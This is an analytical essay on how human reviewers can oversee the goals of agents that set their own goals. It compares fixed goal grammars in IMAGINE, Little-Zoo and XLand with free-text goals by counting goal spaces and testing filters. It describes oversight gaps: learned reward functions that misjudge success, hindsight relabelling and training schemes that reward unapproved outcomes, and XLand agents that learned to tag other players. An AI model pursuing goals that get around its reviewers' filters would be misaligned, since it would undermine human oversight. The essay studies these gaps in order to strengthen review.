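# Fixed goal grammars and free-text goals in agents that set their own goals: reviewability against open-endedness

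## How agents set their own goals, and what a reviewer can check

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Normally an engineer writes the reward function and so decides what the agent will learn to do. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal) generates its own goals, pursues them, and judges whether it has reached them. The idea comes largely from developmental robotics, which models machine learning on how children learn. It is appealing because such an agent could keep acquiring skills after the engineer's list of tasks runs out.

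An agent that picks its own goals may pick bad ones. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, imagine an agent that decides everything for itself, without regard to human needs or ethics, and call it "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose that people keep some influence through teaching, by shaping either the goals the agent can represent or how it samples among them.

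How much influence a person has over an agent that sets its own goals depends heavily on the language in which the agent states them. Some designers fix that language in advance, with a small vocabulary and a few rules for combining words, so a person can inspect it before the agent starts. Others let a language model write goals in any words, which may produce goals that no designer thought of.

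### The autotelic loop

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). The goal embedding, *z*, is the agent's compact internal representation of the goal. The goal-achievement function, *R*, measures progress towards the goal and supplies the reward. Often *R* returns 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, the words "heat the blue pot" are not a goal without a function that can determine whether the blue pot is hot.

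The loop then runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the starting state of its environment.
2. The goal generator, the component that proposes the next goal, picks one.
3. The goal-conditioned policy, a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns an action, acts until the episode ends.
4. The agent stores what it saw and did in memory.
5. The agent draws a batch of past experience and relabels some of it with goals other than the one it was pursuing at the time, so that a failed attempt at one goal can serve as a lesson in another. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling.
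6. The goal-achievement function scores the batch, and training adjusts the policy to score higher.
7. In more ambitious designs the agent also updates its goal embeddings, its goal-achievement function and its way of choosing goals.

With hindsight relabelling, an agent that tries to open a jar and accidentally knocks over a pot can record the episode as a successful attempt at knocking over pots, and get better at it. A reviewer who checks only the goal generator will miss that goal.

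Designs differ in how much of this loop the agent learns. In the simplest, an engineer supplies the embeddings, the set of valid goals and the goal-achievement functions, and the agent only chooses among the goals. The survey still counts such an agent as autotelic, and Colas and colleagues point out that one can make many ordinary systems autotelic by treating the goal sampler as part of the agent. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) similarly requires goal generation to be "fully internal to the agent". Neither definition requires the agent to invent its own vocabulary, so an agent can be autotelic even if a person has already seen every goal it could set.

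The agent also needs a curriculum, an order in which to practise its goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the whole subject, gives the common rule of thumb that a good goal is neither too hard nor too easy to learn. Success rates alone are a poor guide to this. An agent that succeeds half the time may be halfway to mastery, or the outcome may just depend on luck. Many designers therefore track learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate over recent practice. If Pₜ(g) is the probability of success on goal *g* after *t* episodes, the usual estimate is

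LP(g) ≈ Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)

and the agent favours goals where this number is large in either direction, since a sharp fall means that it is forgetting something.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) show how much the curriculum can matter. They tested agents in Little-Zoo, a text game with about 20 million goals. Each goal pairs an instruction such as "grow lion" with a set of available objects, and most goals are impossible because a necessary object is missing. For the main experiment they drew 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores, and trained a small language model for 500,000 episodes. A second copy of the model learned to predict the agent's success on each goal, so that practice on one goal informed the estimates for similar ones. The agent reached at least 90% success in every category of feasible goal, while agents that sampled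 goals uniformly or kept a separate record for each goal did not. An agent given expert-made goal categories learned faster still.

This kind of curriculum steers the agent away from impossible goals but not from harmful ones. If the agent can learn a harmful goal, its learning progress on that goal is high, so it practises the goal more.

### A grammar small enough to count

A goal grammar is a fixed vocabulary and a set of rules for combining its words, which define every goal the agent can state. A free-text goal is written by a language model with no fixed vocabulary or sentence form. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, describe the set of goals their free-text agent can set as "virtually unbounded".

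Suppose a kitchen robot's goal grammar has two verbs (open, heat), three colours (red, blue, green) and four objects (can, jar, pot, box). Every goal has the form "heat the red can", so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 goals. Each is a single atomic predicate, the smallest statement a goal can contain. If a goal is instead an ordered sequence of two such steps, with repeats allowed, as in "open the red can, then heat the red can", there are 24 × 24 = 576 goals. With three steps, there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824.

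Suppose the designer adds a single noun, "battery".

| Steps in a goal | Goals with four objects | Goals with five objects | Goals the new noun adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | 576 | 900 | 324 | 56% |
| 3 | 13,824 | 27,000 | 13,176 | 95% |

At ten seconds a goal, a person can read the 24 single-step goals in four minutes and the 13,824 three-step goals in about 38 hours. Adding the word "battery" to the grammar nearly doubles the three-step list, which then takes 75 hours to read.

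### Exhaustive, rule and per-goal review

Exhaustive review means reading every goal the language can express, so it requires a fixed language and a short list of goals. It is the obvious choice for the 24 single-step goals.

In rule review, the reviewer approves the vocabulary and the rules for combining words instead of approving each goal. This also requires a fixed language, but the number of possible goals hardly matters. A reviewer who sees that a robot should neither heat nor open a battery can remove the word "battery", which eliminates 13,176 three-step goals. However, rule review can miss dangerous combinations of approved words. Suppose that the cans start sealed and may burst when heated. Opening the red can and then heating it is harmless, but heating it before opening it is dangerous, and both goals use approved words in an approved form.

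Per-goal review means that a person or a model checks each goal when the generator proposes it. It needs no fixed language, so it is the only kind of review that also works for free text. The work grows with the length of training. The agent that Gaven and colleagues trained picked a goal for each of 500,000 episodes, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need nearly 1,400 hours. With a fixed list, the reviewer can save and reuse every verdict, so checking 25,000 distinct goals takes at most about 70 hours. Free text has no such limit, because a language model can word the same aim in hundreds of ways. A second model can do the checking instead, which saves that time but adds the model's own mistakes.

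*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models with people in a controlled experiment and found that they chose different goals. This is evidence against assuming that a model will propose roughly the goals people would because it learned from human writing, and it weakens the case for checking a model's goals only lightly or not at all. The task was simple, though, and choosing differently from people doesn't necessarily mean choosing badly.

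### Allowlists, denylists and their errors

A reviewer who does not read everything needs either an allowlist of what the agent may pursue, with everything else refused, or a denylist of what it may not pursue, with everything else permitted. The terms come from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an allowlist as "an approved list or register of entities" that hold some privilege. *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a CodePath teaching guide, recommends an allowlist wherever one can list the legitimate values, and a denylist only where those values are open-ended, as in free-form text.

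This applies to goals almost unchanged. A goal grammar is already an allowlist, since the robot cannot state any goal outside it. With free text, the reviewer mostly has to rely on a denylist, and a denylist of phrases is easy to evade. For example, one that forbids "heat the red can" would still allow "warm up the crimson tin". But a grammar can also be too broad. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, cautions that an overly broad allowlist degrades into a denylist in practice, and a grammar of 27,000 goals that nobody has thought about is a fair example.

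A filter makes a false acceptance when it lets an unacceptable goal through, and a false rejection when it refuses an acceptable one. Its recall is the share of unacceptable goals that it rejects. We can calculate all of these exactly for the kitchen robot if we assume that there is one sealed can of each colour and that an opened can stays open. Of the 576 two-step goals, 132 are unacceptable because they involve heating a sealed can. A crude denylist that refuses any goal with a "heat the … can" step rejects 135 goals. Its recall is 100%, and its three false rejections are the goals that open a can and then heat it. Among three-step goals, the same list refuses 189 of the 9,450 acceptable ones, or 2%.

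If the reviewer forgets to list the green can, the denylist catches 90 of the 132 dangerous two-step goals, a recall of 68%, and misses the other 42. A better rule would be to reject any goal that heats a can unless an earlier step opens it. This would block every dangerous goal and no safe ones, and it takes only a few lines of code because the vocabulary is fixed.

Evaluators can't calculate exactly what share of unacceptable free-text goals a filter catches (its recall), because no complete list of unacceptable goals exists. They have to estimate recall from a sample, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the sample resembles the goals the generator later writes. Even a filter with high recall can pass many unacceptable goals. If 1% of 500,000 proposed goals were unacceptable, a filter with 95% recall would pass 250 of them. A filter that refuses everything has perfect recall,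 so recall means little without a measure of false rejections.

### Finite, readable and machine-checkable

The word "reviewable", applied to a goal language, covers three separate properties. A language is finite if the number of possible goals has a limit. Finiteness alone is of little use to a reviewer, since even text of exactly 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is finite, with about 10⁹⁴ possible strings. A language is readable if a person can read all of its goals in a reasonable time. Its meanings are machine-checkable if a program can decide exactly whether a given behaviour satisfies a given goal.

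Real systems combine these properties differently. Little-Zoo has a finite set of goals and a binary success function that tests whether each one was met, but reading all 20 million goals at ten seconds each would take about 28 working years. The list of instructions alone is shorter, though whether an instruction is possible depends on the objects around the agent. The IMAGINE agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) has a grammar of 256 achievable goals, which a person can read in under an hour. However, the agent learns its goal-achievement function, so it may misjudge success. A goal program is a goal written as code that scores a behaviour. The language for writing these programs can allow an unlimited number of goals, and a computer can still run each one. A free-text goal such as "Leave the kitchen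 nicer than you found it" has no exact test.

Machine-checkable meanings deserve more weight than they usually get, because the agent learns whatever the goal-achievement function rewards. A reviewer who approves the words "heat the blue pot" has done little to limit what the agent learns if the function also rewards a pot on fire. Goals that require events in a certain order are harder to check, even in a tiny grammar. If a can is open and hot, the order in which it was opened and heated cannot be determined from that state alone, so the function needs a record of the episode. The reinforcement learning methods that the survey covers, however, judge goals from a single state.

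### The trade-off

A looser goal language might give an agent more expressivity and more novelty. Expressivity is the range of distinct aims that the language can state. Counting sentences overstates it, because "open the red jar, then open the blue jar" and its reverse both end with the same two open jars. Colas and colleagues call a single outcome novel if it differs in meaning from those the agent already knows, and call a set of outcomes diverse if they lie far apart and cover the possibilities well. An agent with a small grammar can reach many novel outcomes early in training and then run out of them.

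The survey openly favours the looser kind. It argues that an agent sampling goals from a bounded space that an engineer defined in advance falls short of acquiring skills in an open-ended way. It also expects the range of possible behaviours to become intractable for the experimenter, and calls this "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents", though it is the main difficulty for a reviewer.

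A designer can measure effects that matter to both sides of the disagreement by replacing a fixed grammar with free text, in the same environment and with the same learner. The designer can measure how many more unacceptable goals get through and how many more hours of review it takes to keep that number down. The designer can also measure how much the agent gains in the variety of its goals, the share that are feasible, and its success on tasks it never practised.

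## IMAGINE: a grammar of 256 goals

IMAGINE, the agent that Colas and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the easiest goal-setting agents to review. It starts with no words, learns them from a simulated teacher, and recombines them into goals that the teacher never mentioned. Its vocabulary is small enough for a reviewer to list every goal it could express and work out exactly which ones a prohibition would cover.

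### The Playground world and its grammar

IMAGINE learns in Playground, a two-dimensional square that contains the agent, drawn as a hand, and three objects. The agent can move around, pick up one object at a time, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow if they get food or water, but plants need water. Each object has a position, a size, a colour (some shade of red, blue or green) and one of 32 types:

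- ten animals: dog, cat, chameleon, human, fly, parrot, mouse, lion, pig, cow
- ten plants: cactus, carnivorous, flower, tree, bush, grass, algae, tea, rose, bonsai
- ten pieces of furniture: door, chair, desk, lamp, table, cupboard, sink, window, sofa, carpet
- two supplies: water, food

Every goal is a short sentence that begins with "go", "grasp" or "grow". "Go" takes one of nine zones: the centre, the four sides and the four corners. "Grasp" and "grow" usually take a colour or the word "any", followed by an object type or a category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grow any plant". The categories for "grasp" are living thing, animal, plant, furniture and supply, and "grow" takes only the first three. Either verb can also take a colour alone, as in "grasp any red thing".

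We can rebuild the number of goals from these word lists.

| Sentence form | Calculation | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| go + zone | 9 | 9 |
| grasp + colour or "any" + type or category | 4 × (32 + 5) | 148 |
| grasp any + colour + thing | 3 | 3 |
| grow + colour or "any" + living type or category | 4 × (20 + 3) | 92 |
| grow any + colour + thing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 255 |

Colas and colleagues report 256 goals, one more than their word lists account for. The extra goal makes no difference to their results, but a reviewer who had to approve the whole list should ask what it is. Reading the words is also worthwhile, because the list of animals includes "human", which makes "grasp any human" and "grow blue human" valid goals.

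### How the agent imagines goals

At the end of each episode, a hand-written program called the social partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent drops "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its list of known goals. Until it receives its first description, the agent has no sentences to choose from, so it pursues a random string of numbers. No reviewer could read such a goal, but this phase is short.

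Colas and colleagues kept 64 of the goals out of the partner's descriptions to test whether agents could go beyond what they had heard. An agent can reach most of these 64 by imagining goals.

1. The agent compares the sentences it knows and finds pairs that differ by exactly one word. It treats the two differing words as interchangeable.
2. It merges these pairs into larger groups. If "lion" is interchangeable with "cat" and "cat" with "lamp", all three go into one group.
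3. It takes a known sentence and replaces one word with another from the same group.
4. It discards any result that it already knows, and keeps the rest as imagined goals.

For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp green tree", it can imagine "grow green tree". Once it starts imagining, it draws half of the goals it pursues from the known list and half from the imagined one.

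The method doesn't account for what words mean, so it also turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible. Because "red" can replace "any" in "grasp any lion", the method turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing", which is nonsense.

With the full set of described goals, the method produces 136 new sentences, all listed in the supplement to the IMAGINE paper. Of these, 56 are achievable goals that the partner never described, 56 are instructions to grow furniture or supplies, 12 are unachievable directions such as "go center top", and 12 are ungrammatical, such as "go left right". By this count, 41% of the imagined goals are achievable, although Colas and colleagues report 45%.

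The agent swaps words only in sentences its partner has used, not in ones it has imagined, so the list of goals stops growing. By the count above, the partner can describe 191 goals and the agent can imagine another 136. A person could read all 327 in about 55 minutes, and would then have seen every goal the agent could imagine, including those that may be new to the agent and its partner.

### Who controls the words

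The agent can only recombine words it has heard. Colas and colleagues kept the word "flower" out of all the partner's descriptions, so the agent could never imagine any of the eight goals that contain it. Whoever writes the descriptions therefore decides which words the agent can use in its goals.

This control is less fine-grained than it looks, because the partner cannot approve one sentence containing a new word without making others possible. A single description, such as "grasp red flower", would make "flower" interchangeable with "dog" and "tree", and the agent could then produce the other seven flower goals by swapping words.

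The agent can also pursue a goal that its partner never described. The partner described grasping particular animals, such as a red cat, but never used the sentence "grasp any animal". The agent could still imagine that goal by swapping the verb in "grow any animal". The agent was already good at achieving this goal before it started imagining goals, because it had learned the meanings of "grasp" and "animal" separately. Sigaud and colleagues write that IMAGINE can generate "novel creative goals that its tutor did not mention".

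The partner also controls the agent's surroundings. When the agent chooses a goal, the partner puts the necessary objects in the scene, such as a red cat for "grasp red cat". If the partner did not supply cats, the agent could not practise many of the goals that involve them, even if it imagined those goals.

Most of the partner's influence can come early. In one experiment, agents that imagined goals had the partner for only the first 10% of episodes, yet they did better on the withheld goals than agents that had the partner throughout but could not imagine goals. When Colas and colleagues spread the same amount of feedback over all of training, the agents that imagined goals only matched those that did not. These experiments used five random seeds, half the usual number. If the early result holds more widely, a reviewer should concentrate on what the agent hears at the beginning of training.

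The partner in Playground is a program with a word list, but *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) argues that agents should be immersed in human language and culture, which would help them imagine more diverse and abstract goals. It also predicts that such agents would learn our cultural norms. Immersion might give them better goals than a word list would, but no single person would control the vocabulary.

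### Banning a kind of goal

Suppose a reviewer wants to stop the agent from grasping animals. Deleting the ten animal names and the word "animal" from the vocabulary would remove 44 grasping goals, such as "grasp red cat", but also 44 harmless goals about growing animals.

Deleting the animal words also fails to do what the reviewer wanted. The goals "grasp any red thing" and "grasp any living thing" contain no animal words, but the agent can satisfy either by grasping a red cat. Seven such goals survive the deletion, three that mention only a colour and four that mention living things. The deletion therefore catches 44 of the 51 goals that the agent can satisfy by grasping an animal, a recall of 86%.

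The reviewer can catch the other seven by checking which objects each sentence covers instead of which words it contains. Playground has 32 object types in three colours, which makes 96 kinds of object, 30 of them animals. A short program can list the kinds of object that would satisfy each of the 151 grasping goals and reject the goal if any of them is an animal. This rejects all 51 unacceptable goals and keeps the 100 grasping goals that cover only plants, furniture and supplies, along with every goal about growing animals.

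This check takes away a goal that the agent could have pursued harmlessly, since grasping a red sofa also achieves "grasp any red thing". A reviewer who wants to keep the goal could instead change what counts as achieving it. In IMAGINE, that means changing the partner's descriptions, because the agent learns its goal-achievement function from them. After each episode, the agent assumes that it failed at every known goal the partner did not mention. If the partner says "grasp any red thing" when the agent picks up a red sofa, but not when it picks up a red cat, the agent should learn that grasping a red cat does not achieve the goal.

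The agent can imagine goals that its partner never described, so the filter has to come after the word-swapping step. IMAGINE's goal generator also supplies the goals used in hindsight relabelling, so one filter on the generator's lists would cover those goals too.

The ban can still fail in three ways. First, the check needs sentences with a definite meaning, and "grasp red blue thing" has none. The easy fix is to refuse any sentence the grammar does not allow. This loses nothing, since none of those sentences describes an achievable goal.

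A more serious problem is that the learned goal-achievement function may not match the official meaning of a sentence. In a preliminary test, Colas and colleagues measured the function's accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a function that detects every success and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.98 on the goals the partner described but only 0.64 on the withheld ones. A reviewer who approves "grasp any plant" should also test whether the function rewards the agent for holding a cat.

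Finally, banning a goal does not prevent the agent from taking related actions. An agent that carries a cat to the top of the square still satisfies "go top". Preventing that would require penalizing the agent for holding animals or restricting the gripper.

### What the agent gains by imagining

Colas and colleagues compared agents that began to imagine goals early in training (after 6,000 episodes), halfway through (after 48,000), or never. They ran each version with ten random seeds and tested it 30 times on each of the 64 withheld goals. Agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. The standard deviation was about 10 percentage points in both groups, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On goals that the partner had described, the agents already succeeded 95% of the time.

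The clearest example is growing plants, which the partner never described, though it did describe growing animals. Before the agents imagined any goals, they treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often, though food had no effect on plants. Once they began to practise goals like "grow green tree", their learned goal-achievement function rewarded them only for bringing water, and they gradually switched to water.

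The researchers also counted "interesting interactions", which are outcomes that a person watching would take to be deliberate. The counts cover the last 600 episodes and include interactions the agent wasn't aiming for. The paper plots these counts but doesn't tabulate them. Agents that imagined goals had clearly higher counts for interactions related to the withheld goals and about the same counts for those related to the described goals. They also did more of a third kind, bringing food or water to furniture and other supplies. The researchers treat this as a sign of healthy exploration, like a child trying to feed a doll. But a reviewer might not want a household robot to bring water to lamps, and this measure counts that as a gain.

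Colas and colleagues replaced word-swapping with several alternatives to find out which properties of the imagined goals mattered. They described each alternative by its coverage (the share of withheld goals that the agent imagines) and its precision (the share of imagined goals that are achievable).

| Way of imagining goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on withheld goals, compared with no imagination |
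|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping | 87.5% | 45% | Higher |
| Word-swapping, half the goals removed at random | 44% | 45% | Higher |
| Word-swapping, with extra random sentences | 87.5% | Below 45% | No significant difference |
| Perfect list of the withheld goals | 100% | 100% | Higher, and similar to word-swapping |
| Random sequences of words | Near zero | Near zero | No significant difference |

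Precision seems to matter more than coverage. Removing half of the imagined goals still left a significant gain, but diluting them with random sentences eliminated it. This suggests that a reviewer's filter that rejects some acceptable goals by mistake would do the agent little harm, and one that removes nonsense might even help. However, the experiment removed goals at random, and banning a whole category might do more harm.

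In the same experiment, agents did about as well on the plant-growing goals that the researchers had removed as on the ones they had kept. Practice on "grow red tree" also improved performance on "grow blue tree". So a reviewer who deletes a goal from the list may not stop an agent from learning to achieve it.

The gains also depended on how the agent processed its surroundings, because imagined goals are only useful to an agent that can already guess roughly what they mean. The successful agents used a neural network that applied the same calculations to each object separately, so skills learned on one object transferred to others. Agents whose network processed the whole scene at once succeeded on about 15% of withheld goals with imagination and 17% without it.

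These results come from one small world with simple sentences. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, who later built an agent with free-text goals, claim that IMAGINE could not go beyond a hand-written goal list in a kitchen world.

### MAGELLAN: choosing from a larger list

MAGELLAN, the 2025 system that learns to predict its own progress, builds on Playground, but its language model chooses goals from a fixed list instead of imagining new ones. Its text world, Little-Zoo, has only 25 nouns: six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores, and water. With the verbs "grasp" and "grow", that makes 50 instructions. Gaven and colleagues also count the four things in the scene as part of the goal. Each can be any of the 25, so there are 50 × 25⁴ = 19,531,250 goals.

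A reviewer can read the 50 instructions in about eight minutes, which makes review much easier than for grammars like XLand's, which have too many instructions to read. But the rules of Little-Zoo make the ban on grasping animals harder to enforce. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a plant, feed it to a herbivore such as a cow, then pick up the grown cow and release it on the baby lion. The instruction "grow lion" therefore requires the agent to grasp an animal, although neither its wording nor the final outcome shows this. The ban would need to cover 18 of the 50 instructions: the 12 about grasping animals and the six about growing carnivores. A reviewer who only checked which objects satisfy each sentence would miss the six about carnivores, so the reviewer also has to know how Little-Zoo works.

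The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the model to predict success, using the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts, and keeps the last 100 versions of this copy. It estimates learning progress on a goal by comparing the predictions of the newest and oldest versions, and the agent chooses goals in proportion to the size of the change. The agent picks all its goals at random at first, and 20% of them at random later.

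Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictor on goals the agent had never practised, using eight random seeds. On average, its predictions differed from the agent's true success rate by 0.11. A method that kept a separate record for each goal was off by 0.53, because it had to assume zero success on any new goal. Grouping the goals by hand into expert categories did slightly better than the predictor, with an error of 0.09.

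Agents that could judge unfamiliar goals did better when the goals changed. The researchers paused training at ten points, replaced every goal with an unseen one, and continued for 50,000 episodes. Late in training, agents that used MAGELLAN kept their high success rates, while agents that chose goals at random or kept separate records got worse and did not recover. But the predictor had to learn along with the agent. When the researchers froze its language model, the agent got no further than growing plants.

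This may not scale well. In the full set of 20 million goals, 92% are impossible, and random exploration was too slow to find the rest within the computing budget, so the researchers trained on smaller sets with a lower share of impossible goals. They also advise against generalising their results to real-world learning, because they only tested small models in controlled environments.

An agent may acquire a forbidden skill by practising permitted ones, so a reviewer could still use a predictor like this to estimate the agent's chance of succeeding at each forbidden goal without letting it try. Gaven and colleagues used the predictor to plan training and did not test it as a safety check. Its predictions were weakest for growing carnivores, the hardest category, with an average error of 0.30. It tended to overestimate the agent's ability there, which would be safer for a reviewer than underestimating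 it.

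## XLand: a goal grammar too large to read

DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world, and trained agents in it (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). XLand's goal grammar is as rigid as IMAGINE's 256-goal grammar, but it produces too many goals for anyone to read them all. A reviewer therefore has to approve the parts of goals instead of whole goals, and some harms don't show up in the parts.

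### Predicates, options and goals

An XLand world holds up to three players, who walk around, carry objects and use one gadget each. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. Each player has a goal and cannot see the other players' goals.

The atomic predicates are relations between two things, which are either true or false at any moment. There are four relations: near (within a metre), see, hold and on. Any predicate can also take a "not". The goals that Stooke and colleagues used for testing combine predicates in two steps. The word "and" joins up to three predicates into an option, and the word "or" joins up to three options into a goal. For example, a goal with two options might read:

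(hold a purple sphere **and** be near a yellow sphere) **or** (be near a yellow sphere **and** see the opponent **and** the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

An episode has 900 steps, and the simulation gives the agent a reward of 1 at every step in which at least one option is true. The agent learns no part of this calculation, so the reward always matches the official meaning of the goal, unlike in IMAGINE.

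Stooke and colleagues list all 212 predicates, not counting negations. Of these, 18 are about holding, 54 about being near, 74 about seeing and 66 about standing or lying on a coloured floor. Their text mentions five floor colours, but the list has six, so a reviewer should read the list. Reading it takes a few minutes and shows that no goal can mention tagging.

### Counting the goals

Stooke and colleagues put the number of predicates available in practice at about 200. A goal with three options of three predicates has nine slots, which can be filled in 200⁹ ways, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Many of these express the same goal, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A". Ignoring order leaves about 4 × 10¹⁷. Negations raise the count again, because not holding the yellow sphere is a different goal from holding it.

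Stooke and colleagues state that there are more than 10¹⁸ goals of this size and more than 10³⁷ two-player games, where a game is one goal for each player. They prove a formula for the minimum number of distinct goals, assuming that players can satisfy the predicates independently of each other. The formula gives a minimum of only 2 × 10¹⁷ goals for 200 predicates, including negations, but about 2.5 × 10²⁰ for the 212 listed predicates plus their negations.

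The difference hardly matters to a reviewer. Reading 10¹⁸ goals at one a second would take one person 32 billion years. It would take everyone on Earth, working together without a break, about four years.

The program that writes XLand's two-player games uses only part of the grammar. It picks three predicates at random, changes the colours of the objects to get three more, and builds both players' goals from those six. This allows at most about 7 × 10¹⁴ goals, and reading them all at one per second would still take 22 million years.

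A grammar can become this large even when every sentence is plain English. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) trains agents to follow instructions in a two-dimensional world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. A grammar of twelve short rules generates the instructions, and a typical instruction is "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". We can recompute the total number of instructions from the rules.

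1. An object description has an article (the, a), an optional colour (six colours or none), a noun, and an optional location (four locations or none). Each of the four nouns therefore has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions.
2. The agent can go to any object (280 clauses), pick up anything but a door (210), open a door (70), or put one object next to another (210 × 280 = 58,800). That makes 59,360 clauses.
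3. One clause, or two joined by "and", gives about 3.5 billion sentences.
4. Joining two of these with "then" or "after you" gives about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, the number that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report.

XLand limits the number of connecting words in each goal to keep it readable, and each goal is, but reading all the possible goals at one per second would take nearly 800 billion years.

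### Reviewing the parts

Reviewing the rules in XLand is much easier than it would seem from these numbers, because each goal joins its options with "or". A goal with three options rewards the agent in exactly the states that satisfy at least one of them. If every option describes only acceptable states, so does every goal built from them. A reviewer therefore needs to read only the possible options, not whole goals.

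| What the reviewer reads | Number | Time at one a second, without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Single predicates | 200 | 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 19,900 | 5.5 hours |
| Triples | 1,313,400 | 15 days |
| Whole goals | More than 10¹⁸ | More than 32 billion years |

Negations multiply the number of triples by eight, so the full list of 212 predicates gives about 12.5 million triples. Reading them all would take 145 days, though a team could do it.

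Some decisions take much less work. A reviewer who doesn't want the agent to hold the yellow sphere can delete that predicate, which removes about 4% of the strings, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹, at once. Vocabulary changes have an even larger effect in BabyAI, where deleting the word "box" halves the number of clauses and removes 94% of the instructions, most of which were probably harmless.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted parts. Suppose the purple sphere is a kitchen knife and the white floor is a nursery. The agent may hold the knife or enter the nursery, but it should not do both at once. The reviewer can keep both predicates and reject any option that combines them. This removes only about 0.04% of the strings, and the agent can still learn to use knives and visit nurseries.

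The reviewer also has to look for other descriptions of the same harm. The single predicate "the purple sphere is on the white floor" doesn't mention the agent, but an agent with this goal will probably carry the knife into the nursery.

The main reason to read triples is to find problematic combinations of predicates that look innocent individually. A reviewer who first marked the suspicious predicates and read only the triples containing one would miss all of these combinations. With ten suspicious predicates out of 200, this shortcut would leave about 188,000 triples, or 52 hours of reading.

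### Harm that the parts don't show

Reviewing the rules works when one option describes a state in which the harm is visible, but not when the harm depends on where the agent is, what it does along the way, or who else is there.

The same goal can require different behavior in different worlds. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow one and both are in plain view, the agent walks to the nearer one. If the only visible sphere is on a high ledge, the agent may have to move other objects to climb up. XLand has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts for a world of nine by nine tiles, so nobody can check every goal in every layout.

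In one test, Stooke and colleagues put an agent below a ledge with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. No XLand predicate refers to slabs, so a reviewer who read only the predicates would not have considered what an agent might do with one.

Two goals that are harmless on their own can conflict. In one XLand game, the first player wants the black cube on the blue floor and not on the red one, and the second player wants the reverse. A reviewer would have to read pairs of goals to find such conflicts, and there are more than 10³⁷ pairs.

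Tagging is a clearer example of behavior that a review of the goal grammar would miss. No goal mentions tagging, but the trained agents learned to tag other players who held an object related to the agents' own goals, whatever those players intended. If being tagged were painful, this would be the most obvious harm in XLand.

An XLand goal describes a single moment, so it cannot require one event to happen before another. Reviewers don't have to read sequences, but they can't learn from the goal what route the agent will take. An agent whose goal is to put the knife on the kitchen floor might pass through the nursery on the way. BabyAI's grammar can express order, and a program checks whether the agent's actions satisfied the instruction. But the instructions still leave many steps unstated. An agent told to open a door may first need to find a key and move whatever blocks its path.

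The training method can also reward behavior that the reviewer never approved. In the first two rounds of training, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the agent for alternately satisfying and undoing its goal, to encourage exploration. An agent with the approved goal of keeping the knife out of the nursery would also be rewarded for putting it there. A reviewer can catch this by checking the negation of every option. Negating a goal of this size produces only options of up to three predicates, which the 12.5 million triples already include.

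### XLand 2.0: few goals and many tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) dropped "and" and "or" from XLand's goals, so each goal is a single predicate or its negation. This makes the goals much easier to read but much less informative. With 12 kinds of object and a handful of relations, a player on its own has roughly 500 possible goals, which a reviewer could read in under ten minutes.

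The variety comes from production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. A task can have several rules, and the designers can hide some or all of them from the agent. Bauer and colleagues estimate there are at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks.

In one XLand task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. The agent has to discover which pair of objects will produce one, while combining another pair destroys the materials it needs. A reviewer who reads only the goal "hold a black cube" learns almost nothing about what the agent will do to reach it. If combining two of the objects were dangerous, the danger would be in the production rules, so the reviewer would have to approve those as well. The production rules also have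 a fixed grammar.

### What the agents learned

XLand's agents do not choose their own goals. A separate program in the training system proposes tasks and keeps those that suit the agent's current ability. It rejects a task if the agent already does well on it, if the agent cannot reliably beat a player that moves at random, or if the random player does well. The system is autotelic only if we count this program as part of the agent. The separation helps reviewers because they can put a filter between the program and the agent, where the agent's learning doesn't affect it. Stooke and colleagues filtered only for difficulty and for overlap with the test tasks.

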